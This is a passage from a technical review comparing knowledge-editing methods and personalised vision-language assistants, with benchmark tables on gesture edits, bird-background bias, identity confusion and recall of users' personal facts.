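| Model | Follows the text, % | Follows the image of the text, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 65 |
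| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82 | 89 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93 | 77 |

The Qwen model that mostly kept its old answers in MMKC-Bench's multiple-choice questions follows the evidence here more than 80% of the time. A full passage may influence the model more than a changed label does, and the question here doesn't require it to recognise anything in a photograph. How often the model keeps its old answers therefore depends heavily on how researchers test it.

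The order of conflicting passages can also affect which one a model follows. On ConflictQA, Lee and colleagues gave models two contradictory passages, one as text and one as an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever came last, and reversing the order changed the preferred format for 8 of the 13 models. IKE puts the new fact immediately before the question, which probably helps the model follow it. But if a system retrieved two conflicting edits, their order could determine the answer.

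Showing a model an image of a passage tests reading, so these results are weak evidence about recognising a gesture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) is closer to that problem. It reports that models follow the image by default when its contents contradict what they know. This finding doesn't help with the offside edit, because the photograph looks the same whether the signal means offside or a substitution.

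It may also be possible to make a model rely more on its prompt. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*, An, Nie and colleagues (2026) prune neurons that hold stored knowledge and strengthen the prompt's influence on the output. They report large improvements over earlier methods without extra training. However, pruning would give up some of the benefit a stored-example editor gets from leaving the model unchanged.

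### Why IKE can still lead

IKE also puts the edit in the prompt, yet it performed best on gesture edits in MMKE-Bench. The most likely explanation is that its demonstrations repeatedly show the model answering from a new fact. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compares the same gesture edits with and without demonstrations while separating the meanings the model already knew from those it didn't.

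Some evidence supports it. VICE reproduced far fewer edits after Wang and colleagues removed its demonstrations. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), Wu, Ye and colleagues used IKE to give photographs of entities false names, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 100% on the new names. In MMKC-Bench's multiple-choice questions about false names for pictured entities, the three models chose the name given in the evidence only 11% to 41% of the time. But the last two experiments use different models and scoring, and LLaVA-1.5 already scored 32.4% on the new names before editing.

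Text-only models seem to need less prompting to use new facts that conflict with their prior knowledge. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J answered in line with most new facts without any demonstrations. Jia and colleagues suggest that language models learn from long texts to combine sources, whereas vision-language models train mostly on isolated image-text pairs.

The strength of the models' prior knowledge may also differ between the benchmarks. MMKC-Bench tests the basic meaning of a gesture, which the models it evaluates have usually learned. MMKE-Bench also tests details of a rule, and LLaVA-1.5 may never have learned where play restarts after a particular signal. In that case, IKE has less prior knowledge to override.

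A model usually has no prior knowledge of a personal fact, so the owner's paragraph about the cat only has to override a guess. That should make personal facts easier to supply through a prompt, but the benchmark scores don't consistently show this. On text questions, IKE's gain was clearly larger for user facts than for visual semantics with only one of the three models. Any advantage from the lack of prior knowledge is apparently small enough for other difficulties to hide it.

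### Birds on water and on land

An edited model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. It might learn to output "offside" when a particular stadium appears in the image, and a test with another photograph from the same match wouldn't reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues built Waterbird-Edit to detect this kind of error.

In one test, the model classifies birds in photographs as land birds or water birds. The edits correct its answers for 500 photographs that it had misclassified. After all 500 edits, the model is tested on another photograph of the same species as in each edit, which may have a different background. A separate vision-language model had labelled each background by whether it contained water.

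The test photographs fall into four groups. The gap in the table is the average score minus the worst group's score, and the last column shows the average when a mask hides everything except the bird. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Editor | Average | Water bird, water | Water bird, land | Land bird, water | Land bird, land | Gap | Background hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
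| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 24.3 | 87.8 |
| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 | 16.1 | 92.4 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 4.7 | 89.0 |

Fine-tuning does worst on water birds in front of water, which should be the easiest case. The choice of edits may be the reason. Of the 125 edit photographs with water in the background, 107 show land birds, because those are the photographs the model had got wrong. Fine-tuning could have taught the model that water in the background means a land bird. LiveEdit makes the more familiar mistake of calling land birds in front of water water birds.

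Gestures carry a similar risk. If most of the photographs used to teach the corrected meaning of a signal come from one competition, a weight update could associate that meaning with the competition's kit or advertising boards. The average score over many test photographs might still be high.

VICE has the smallest gap, at 4.7 points. This is only about two standard errors for a group of 115 photographs, so VICE may have hardly any real weakness in that group. But hiding the background lowers its score from 93.4% to 89.0%, while raising LiveEdit's to 92.4%. VICE compares whole images when it retrieves an edit, so a blank background may make retrieval harder.

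The test also makes accurate retrieval less important for VICE. Every edit has one of two answers, and the full set of 1,136 training and test edits covers only 90 species. VICE can retrieve the wrong photograph and still give the right answer if both birds have the same label, whereas retrieving the corner-kick entry for an offside signal would give the wrong answer.

Some of the labels are also wrong. The Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee are labelled as water birds, although all three live on land. Wang and colleagues selected photographs on which the model disagreed with the label, so mistakes like these are probably overrepresented among the edits. An editor can still learn the label for each species, but the test penalises a model that correctly judges these birds' habitat from their appearance.

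Wang and colleagues designed both VICE and the test, and they compared VICE only with fine-tuning and LiveEdit. They left out IKE and SERAC, so we can't tell from the results whether VICE's advantage comes from storing examples, from its image summaries or from its trained gate. The results are good evidence that an average can hide poor performance in one group, but weaker evidence that stored examples solve this problem.

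### When the old name gets the new answer

Wu and colleagues found another error that the standard questions miss, which they call Entity Identity Confusion. Suppose an edit makes a model call a photograph of the actor Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten". Only the link between the photograph and the name should change, but the edited model may also answer "Joseph Cotten" when asked in text, "Who is the actor Jack Webb?"

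Their benchmark, EC-Bench, tests it with 1,545 edits taken from VLKEB. It also asks questions about the edited photograph that need a further fact. The old-identity test asks for a fact about Webb, with two possible answers, and a high score means that the model still treats the man as Webb. The new-identity test asks an open question about Cotten, such as where the man in the picture died. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, in per cent:

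| Editor | New name for the photograph | Confusion in text | Old identity | New identity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

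The unedited model's confusion score isn't zero because EC-Bench, like MMKE-Bench, scores answers token by token. But the score is far higher after most edits. MEND, which protected unrelated answers well in MMKE-Bench, is among the worst.

Wu and colleagues argue that these updates change the wrong link. The model recognises the man in its earlier layers, but the usual edits change later ones, so the updated model still recognises Webb and then converts his name to Cotten's. MEND's old-identity score fits this account because it stays almost exactly at the unedited level.

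They tested the explanation by fine-tuning different layers of LLaVA-1.5. Confusion stayed low for the earliest layers and rose to nearly 100% for the deepest. In their main comparison, moving fine-tuning to a shallow layer reduced the confusion score from 99.1% to 45.1%, and moving MEND reduced it from 97.2% to 59.7%. After the move, both methods still gave the new name for the edited photograph more than 98% of the time. Fine-tuning the vision side leaves text-only answers unchanged and so avoids confusion, but it disrupts answers to other picture questions, with an image locality of only 18.8%.

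The layer experiment is good evidence that the location of an update matters. The confusion test is incomplete because EC-Bench has no similarly worded question about a third person, such as "Who is the actor Lily Tomlin?" If the model also answered "Joseph Cotten" to that question, it would be giving the new name in response to any question about an actor. In the old-identity test, the old answer is always option A, so a model that prefers the first option would appear to have kept the old identity.

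Stored-example methods can also cause confusion, as the scores for SERAC and IKE show. SERAC's text-only gate probably opens because "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" closely resembles the question stored with the edit. IKE puts the edit before every question, which makes the model more likely to copy the new name. A better gate could prevent both errors, but after a weight update, the confusion is in the model itself and can affect any later question about Webb.

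IKE also has the best new-identity score, at 63.2% compared with 38.8% for MEND. This agrees with the text experiments in which models drew more inferences from a prompt than from a weight update. This test shows the advantage with photographs, although the facts still concern named entities.

### A comparable test for gestures

Wu and colleagues limit EC-Bench to entities and leave other kinds of visual knowledge for future work. For the offside edit, the text-only question "What happens in a substitution?" would serve the same purpose as asking who Jack Webb is. The model should still answer that one player replaces another. If it describes an offside offence instead, the edit has mixed up the two concepts. Asking "What happens at a corner kick?" would show whether the model now gives the offside answer to everything.

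Questions paired with the photograph could then check which meaning the model uses. After the edit, it should answer that the signal reports an offence, not that a player is about to leave the pitch. The questions should vary the order of the options and avoid wording from the stored description.

The photographs also need a design like Waterbird-Edit's. Several officials would make both the edited signal and the corner-kick signal in the same stadiums and kits. The edits and tests would use different sets of backgrounds, and scores would be reported separately for each combination of signal and background. Four groups of 100 photographs each would be enough to detect a gap of about 11 percentage points between two groups when accuracy is near 80%.

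To measure the effect of prior knowledge, the experimenter would ask the model what each signal means before editing it, and report results for known and unknown signals separately. Giving the model the same description with and without IKE's demonstrations would test the explanation for IKE's lead. MEND and a memory-based editor with an image-reading gate should receive the same edits, since testing an in-context editor alone can't show how stored-example editing compares with weight updates.

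The test for the cat is slightly different. The model doesn't have to replace an earlier identity, but it could wrongly apply the owner's fact to other cats. A text question could ask when cats in general should take tablets, and a picture question could show a neighbour's grey cat on the owner's sofa. Another photograph would show the owner's cat in an unfamiliar room, and the model should still answer that she gets her tablet with the evening meal.

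## Studies of assistants personalised to one user

Researchers who build personalised assistants study the same question, mostly without calling it knowledge editing. They use the word "concept" for any person, pet or object that matters to one user and that the model never learned. The user supplies a name and a few photographs. The system must then recognise the concept in new pictures and, ideally, use what the user has said about it. This knowledge can go into parameters trained for that concept or into a record that the system looks up.

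Two systems from 2024, MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, train new parameters for each concept. MyVLM trains a small classifier that detects the concept and a vector that represents it to the language model. Yo'LLaVA adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and trains a few more vectors, called a soft prompt, which the model processes like words placed before the question. RAP, published soon afterwards, keeps a photograph and a description of each concept in a database and puts the closest matches in the prompt. Its developers also fine-tuned the model to use such records, on about 210,000 examples according to *Ego* (Seifi, Gardier and colleagues, 2026). They did this once for all users, so a new concept needs no further training.

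This division doesn't quite match the one between weight-updating and stored-example editors. MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA leave nearly all of the original weights alone, so an owner could delete the cat's vectors as easily as an entry in SERAC's memory. Unlike a RAP record, though, the vectors come from training, and nobody can read them to check what they contain.

### A trained adapter and a readable record

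*Gate-and-Merge* (Ding and Yao, 2026) goes further than Yo'LLaVA by training a LoRA adapter for each concept. For the cat, the owner would supply ten photographs. The system adds a token for the cat to the vocabulary and trains it together with the adapter. Most of the training questions ask whether the cat is in a picture, and the right answer is yes for the owner's photographs and no for about 100 similar-looking pictures from a public collection. The training data also includes captions and short conversations about the cat.

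When a question arrives, a gate decides whether to use the adapter. It opens if the question contains the cat's token or if parts of the image resemble her closely enough:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in\text{top }K}v_j^\top\phi\;\ge\;0.3$$

Here φ is a stored vector for the cat, the v_j are vectors for small patches of the image, and the sum covers the K patches most similar to φ.

If the picture also shows the owner's sister, the gate opens for both adapters and the system merges them. It first removes a random 80% of each adapter's entries and multiplies the rest by five, which keeps the expected change the same. Then, for each weight, it adds up the adapters' changes, discards any whose sign differs from the sum's, and averages the others. If the cat's adapter would raise a weight by 0.3 and the sister's would lower it by 0.1, the merged adapter raises it by 0.3.

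*ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026) requires no training. It stores one photograph of each concept with its CLIP vector. For each pair of concepts, a vision-language model also writes notes on how each differs from the other. For one of two grey cats, the note might be "has a white patch under the chin". For a new photograph, CLIP picks the three most similar concepts, and the model compares them two at a time, with the stored photographs and the notes in its prompt. The concept that wins the most comparisons is the match.

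As Yu and Kweon define it, this retrieval step always returns one of the stored concepts. It would therefore match a neighbour's cat that has no record to one of those concepts, unless a later step rejected the match.

### Recognising the cat

Yu and Kweon report recognition results for both kinds of system on three established benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of a concept's pictures in which each system recognised it. R2P is an earlier retrieval system that stores a photograph and a description and checks each candidate separately.

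| System | What it keeps | MyVLM benchmark, 29 concepts | Yo'LLaVA benchmark, 40 concepts | PerVA, 329 concepts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MyVLM | Trained classifier and vector | 96.6 | Not given | 66.0 |
| Yo'LLaVA | Trained tokens | 97.0 | 94.9 | 75.1 |
| RAP | Photograph and description | 94.4 | 86.0 | 92.9 |
| R2P | Photograph and description | 96.3 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| ReCoG | Photograph and notes on differences | 98.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 |

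Yo'LLaVA does better than RAP and R2P on the two small benchmarks, but on PerVA it scores at least 15 points lower than both. It also accepts 31.0% of the PerVA pictures that don't show the concept, compared with 14.8% for RAP. This is good evidence that stored records work better with a large collection. ReCoG's score of 99.9% for rejecting wrong pictures is less informative, because Yu and Kweon calculated it from the single concept that ReCoG retrieves for each picture, so a picture can produce at most one false match among 329 concepts.

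To make recognition harder, Yu and Kweon built FINGER, a benchmark of look-alikes. One part has 20 bird species chosen because they are mostly black and hard to tell apart, with one stored photograph and 19 test photographs of each. R2P recognised 63.8% of the test photographs and ReCoG 86.3%. They then separated the two things that ReCoG changes:

| What the record contains | Candidates checked separately | Candidates compared in pairs |
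|---|---:|---:|
| A description of each species | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Notes on how species differ | 74.0 | 86.3 |

Comparing candidates in pairs helps only if the record contains the differences. This finding may matter more for gestures than for pets, because many officials make the same signal, just as a bird species has many members, while a pet cat is a single animal. A stored entry for the offside signal should probably include how it differs from the corner-kick signal. None of the editors in the earlier experiments stores such differences. FINGER's results include no system that trains parameters for each concept, so they show how to improve a record but not whether records are better than training for telling look-alikes apart.

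Writing a note for every pair takes 190 model calls for 20 species and 19,900 for 200, but most of these calls are unnecessary. With notes only for each species and its two nearest neighbours, ReCoG needed 26 calls for the 20 black birds and still recognised 85.0%. In a test with all 200 species, a version that used one neighbour per species recognised 56.2%. This was higher than R2P's 48.6%, but low enough that look-alikes remain a serious problem in a large memory.

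Ding and Yao compared their adapters with RAP on 118 concepts, again with similar-looking pictures as wrong answers. These are the results for questions about one concept, in per cent:

| System | Is the concept in the picture? | Questions about a picture | Questions without a picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MyVLM | 63.7 | Not given | Not given |
| Yo'LLaVA | 65.1 | 64.7 | 71.5 |
| Gate-and-Merge | 73.6 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
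| RAP | 85.3 | 72.5 | 53.3 |

The methods with trained parameters score higher than RAP in the last column, but Ding and Yao had removed the photographs from RAP's records for that test. RAP could therefore answer questions like "What is the hair color of" a named person only if the written description mentioned hair. The scores are also uncertain because the paper's text gives different figures (66.4% for Gate-and-Merge, 61.5% for Yo'LLaVA and 50.3% for RAP), although the order is the same.

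The captioning test supports a more convincing criticism of RAP. RAP named the concept in 60.0% of its captions, compared with 55.2% for Gate-and-Merge, but 77.4% of RAP's captions that included the name were exact copies of the stored description. An owner who asked what the cat was doing in a photograph might get the cat's stored description instead of an answer.

Seifi and colleagues compared only systems that supply the model with a stored record. They left out MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA because training for each concept is impractical and earlier studies had found them weaker. Their system, Ego, prompts the model to describe a photographed concept, such as a cat, in keywords and identifies which of the photograph's visual tokens the model attends to as it writes the keywords. Ego stores up to a fifth of the photograph's tokens and adds them to later prompts. With InternVL3-14B on the Yo'LLaVA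 benchmark, Ego's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 80.2, compared with 65.5 for R2P and 63.3 for RAP. RAP found 93.7% of the pictures that showed the concept, but more than half of its matches were false.

Ego also compares different contents for its record. Keywords alone scored 71.3, while all the visual tokens of one photograph scored 84.1. Adding the keywords to those tokens lowered the score to 82.5. Selected tokens from five photographs, which take up the same space as one full photograph, scored 85.7. A few keywords are therefore much less useful than a photograph for recognising a particular cat, which supports the concern about IKE's entries, which seem to be text only, and about VICE's written summaries.

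### Vectors made without training for each concept

Two recent systems fall between the two approaches. *Online-PVLM* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network once to turn photographs of any concept into 256 vectors. The system saves these vectors and supplies them whenever a question needs them, so adding the cat takes a single pass through the network. *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models with In-context Prompt Tuning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that uses at most 20 vectors for a concept's appearance, and fewer if the concept is visually simple. Training also penalises vectors that encode the background, so that the model doesn't learn the sofa instead of the cat.

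Li, Li and colleagues compared more methods at once than the other studies did, using 200 concepts that their network had not seen in training. The table below gives the scores as percentages for questions about a single concept. It includes MC-LLaVA, a successor to Yo'LLaVA that trains tokens for several concepts together.

| Base model | Method | Recognition | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
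| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Photographs in the prompt | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| | MyVLM | 71.8 | 64.5 |
| | Yo'LLaVA | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| | RAP | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| | MC-LLaVA | 82.4 | 81.5 |
| | In-context prompt tuning | 87.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Photographs in the prompt | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| | In-context prompt tuning | 96.3 | 92.0 |

Neither approach is consistently better in these studies. RAP scores slightly higher than MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, but MC-LLaVA, which also trains tokens, scores about 10 points higher than RAP. The base model matters at least as much as the approach. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-VL with plain photographs in its prompt scores higher than any method does on the older LLaVA-NeXT. Many of the comparisons that favour trained tokens over prompting used LLaVA models from 2023 or early 2024, so their results may not hold for current models.

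Bai and colleagues concentrated on scale. Their benchmark, OP-Eval, has 1,292 concepts and about 30,000 questions. They trained on 683 concepts and tested on 608 others, with these results for single concepts:

| Method | Recognition | Other questions | Name appears in caption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL, not personalised | 57.9 | 89.4 | 17.4 |
| InternVL with a 30-word description | 73.5 | 91.2 | 18.6 |
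| PVIT (fine-tuned to use photographs in the prompt) | 90.6 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Online-PVLM | 95.1 | 94.1 | 99.5 |

The untrained prompt contains a written description but no photograph, and Ego's results suggest that a description alone is a weak way to identify anything. PVIT is a fairer comparison for Online-PVLM, and the gap between them is small.

Bai and colleagues list MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA as infeasible at 1,000 concepts, because each concept needs its own training run and many negative pictures. But on the 29 concepts of the MyVLM benchmark, where all three methods could run, Yo'LLaVA's recognition accuracy was 96.4% and Online-PVLM's was 96.75%, a difference that a user with only one concept would hardly notice.

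### Using what the owner said

None of these results shows whether an assistant can recall a personal fact, such as when the cat gets her tablet. Oh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models*, point out that evaluations of MyVLM, Yo'LLaVA and RAP measured name recall, meaning whether the output contains the concept's name. OP-Eval's "other questions" are mostly about colour, shape, position and expression, and the model with no information about the concepts could answer 89.4% of them from the picture.

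Oh and colleagues built a test that does need the user's words. The model receives photographs from earlier conversations, together with what the user said about each, and must write a caption for a new picture. A second model then answers factual questions using only the caption, which should contain the facts about whatever is in the picture and none about look-alikes from other conversations. To improve captions, Oh and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning to use such conversations. Their weight updates therefore teach a general skill, as RAP's fine-tuning does, and the facts about one user stay in the prompt.

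The most detailed test of personal facts is MPRBench, which Kim, Lhim and Park (2026) introduced in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. It covers 69 people and 50 objects, each with reference photographs and a written record of invented facts. A person's record covers habits, preferences, family birthdays and past events, and an object's includes its owner and history. The benchmark has 1,667 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some can be answered from the picture alone, some from the record alone, and the rest require both.

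The table covers the questions that need only the record, plus the average over all questions. Guessing would score 25%. A prediction question might ask what someone would do in a new situation, given a recorded habit. A multi-step question combines facts from the records of two or more people.

| System | Prediction | Multi-step | All record questions | All questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA, record in the prompt | 61.7 | 18.6 | 35.5 | 48.2 |
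| Yo'LLaVA | 43.3 | 14.0 | 25.6 | 33.5 |
| RAP | 53.3 | 4.5 | 23.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, record in the prompt | 90.8 | 17.7 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| TAME (external memory) | 89.2 | 9.1 | 42.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5, record in the prompt | 98.3 | 77.4 | 87.2 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, record in the prompt | 98.3 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 83.1 |

Putting the record in LLaVA's prompt worked better than both Yo'LLaVA and RAP. Kim, Lhim and Park suspect that RAP's fine-tuning on easy recognition tasks weakened the model's reasoning, so a system can store facts in a readable form and still use them badly. Yo'LLaVA's score is weak evidence about whether trained parameters can hold facts, because its tokens represent a concept's appearance. A fairer test would train an adapter on the written record, with the expanded training data that helped KORE, and compare it with putting the same record in the prompt.

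Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, can use a personal record in the prompt very well. Their lead over the open models is largest on multi-step questions. The question about the cat's tablet needs only one fact, and the open Qwen model already does well on questions of that kind.

The wrong options in MPRBench correspond to particular mistakes, such as reasoning about the wrong person or ignoring the record. The most common mistake was choosing the wrong person or object. When Kim, Lhim and Park added irrelevant events to the records, using words from the wrong options, most systems became less accurate. So even with the right paragraph about the cat, the model still has to find her in the picture and, when the question is about tablets, ignore the parts about the shelter and the vacuum cleaner.

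IKE scored higher on reliability than the weight-updating editors on MMKE-Bench, a narrower test of invented user facts. MPRBench includes neither IKE nor a weight-updating editor, so neither benchmark's results can directly confirm the other's.

### Ten turns after the preference

A record in the prompt may become less effective as a conversation goes on. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced a concept to 23 vision-language models, either in words or with two photographs, and asked about it after ten turns of unrelated conversation. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.9% with words and from 57.8% to 52.6% with photographs. In a smaller experiment with LLaVA-1.5-13B, training a LoRA adapter for the concept improved accuracy more than training a soft prompt in the style of Yo'LLaVA.

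MMPB also has questions about a user's likes and dislikes. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reorganises the benchmark because the form of some yes-or-no preference questions lets models take shortcuts. MMPB scores may therefore partly reflect question format.

A text-only experiment found a much steeper decline and provides the strongest evidence for weight updates in this literature. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) treat a preference as a fact to edit into the model. For a user with a peanut allergy, the subject is "restaurants" and the new object is "peanut-free". Their approach, Personalization Editing, uses existing editors such as ROME and fine-tuning. They repeat each edit with up to nine synonyms of the subject and object so that it works for differently worded questions,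 though three were enough for most of the benefit.

In the main test, up to ten turns of unrelated conversation come before a question to which the preference matters, such as a request for Thai restaurants. Another language model judges whether the answer acknowledges the preference at all. The edited models acknowledged preferences at a high rate throughout, while with prompting the rate fell below 20% by the eighth turn.

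The preference seems to have appeared only once in the prompted model's conversation, before all the distracting turns, and this is crucial to the comparison. Huang, Cui and colleagues took the test from PrefEval, an earlier benchmark in which the user states the preference, unrelated turns follow, and the question comes last. They attribute the decline to the lack of "repeated explicit reminders". The edited model's conversation never included the preference, but the model's changed weights were active in every turn.

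Stored-example editors normally work differently from that prompt. IKE puts the edit immediately before each question, and SERAC checks its memory each time. With either design, the allergy would be as close to the question in turn ten as in turn one. Huang, Cui and colleagues did not test retrieval at every turn. They say their dataset is too small for a meaningful retrieval baseline, and cite earlier work in which retrieval had the same difficulty with long conversations. Retrieval can fail when the question doesn't mention the preference, since "Thai restaurants" and "peanut allergy" share no words. But a user with a handful of preferences wouldn't need a search, because the system could include all of them in every prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on the model to remember a preference mentioned once, but weak evidence against an assistant with a memory.

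The scoring is also lenient towards edits that apply too widely. An answer counts if it shows any awareness of the preference, even if the recommendation is poor. An edit that ties "restaurants" to "peanut-free" could also affect a question about where a friend without allergies should eat. Huang, Cui and colleagues checked for side effects with general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores hardly changed, but these tests wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake.

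ROME requires a subject word, and "restaurants" or "hobby" can serve as one. This works only if each user has a separate set of edited weights, since a shared model can't give each user a different answer to "What's my hobby?"

### Editing compared with retrieval

In *PERSONAEDIT*, Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) included a retrieval baseline, which the ten-turn experiment lacks, but they tested a different task. They used survey answers from 30 people to predict their answers to other questions. They grouped questions that produced similar vectors inside Llama 3.1 8B, took a share from each group, and edited each person's answers to those questions into the model. For the baseline, they left the model unchanged and put the three most relevant earlier answers in the prompt, along with basic facts such as age and income. Each person had about 730 test questions.

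| Method | Correct predictions, % |
|---|---:|
| Unedited model, no personal information | 33.38 |
| Basic facts in the prompt | 41.44 |
| Three retrieved answers in the prompt | 43.00 |
| Retrieved answers and basic facts in the prompt | 44.60 |
| Edited model, no personal information in the prompt | 44.67 |
| Edited model with both in the prompt | 47.00 |

The edited model and the full prompt are practically tied, differing by 0.07 points, or about 15 of the 22,017 test questions. Combining them added 2.4 points, and for 25 of the 30 people, the edited model made better predictions than the unedited one with the same prompt. Weight updates and retrieval therefore seem to contribute partly different information. Editing may capture a person's general outlook from many answers, while the prompt supplies the few answers most relevant to the question.

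A stronger model gained more than either method. GPT-5.4 with the full prompt and no editing reached 51.51%.

A person's earlier answers don't determine what they think about a new issue, whereas the owner's paragraph states when the cat gets her tablet. A tie on predicting opinions is therefore compatible with a large advantage for the prompt on recalling stated facts, as in AKEW's results for paragraphs.

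### Memory in deployed assistants

Companies that offer assistants with memory describe records that users or developers can manage. When OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, it said users could ask the assistant to remember something, see what it had saved, and delete individual memories or turn the feature off. Deleting a conversation did not delete the memories saved from it, so an owner who wanted the assistant to forget the cat's tablets would have to delete that memory as well.

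Anthropic's developer documentation from 2025 describes a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, change and delete files of stored information. Claude can read these files in a later session, which brings their contents into its context. The application's developer decides where to store the files and can keep them on their own servers.

Whatever their accuracy, these designs let a user read and correct what the assistant has saved. Saved facts can also carry over to a new model, whereas a trained adapter usually works only with the model it was trained for. Ding and Yao object to stored records on privacy grounds, because the records often contain raw photographs and personal text. With their adapters, the assistant doesn't have to keep that material to answer questions, but training still requires it, and the owner can't inspect an adapter to see what it has retained.

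The companies' choice is weak evidence about accuracy, because cost and easy deletion could explain it even if weight updates produced more correct answers. Neither company's description includes a comparison of its memory with an edited model. Such a comparison would need to store the same users' facts in both forms, ask about them long after the users stated them, and count wrongly applied facts as well as forgotten ones.
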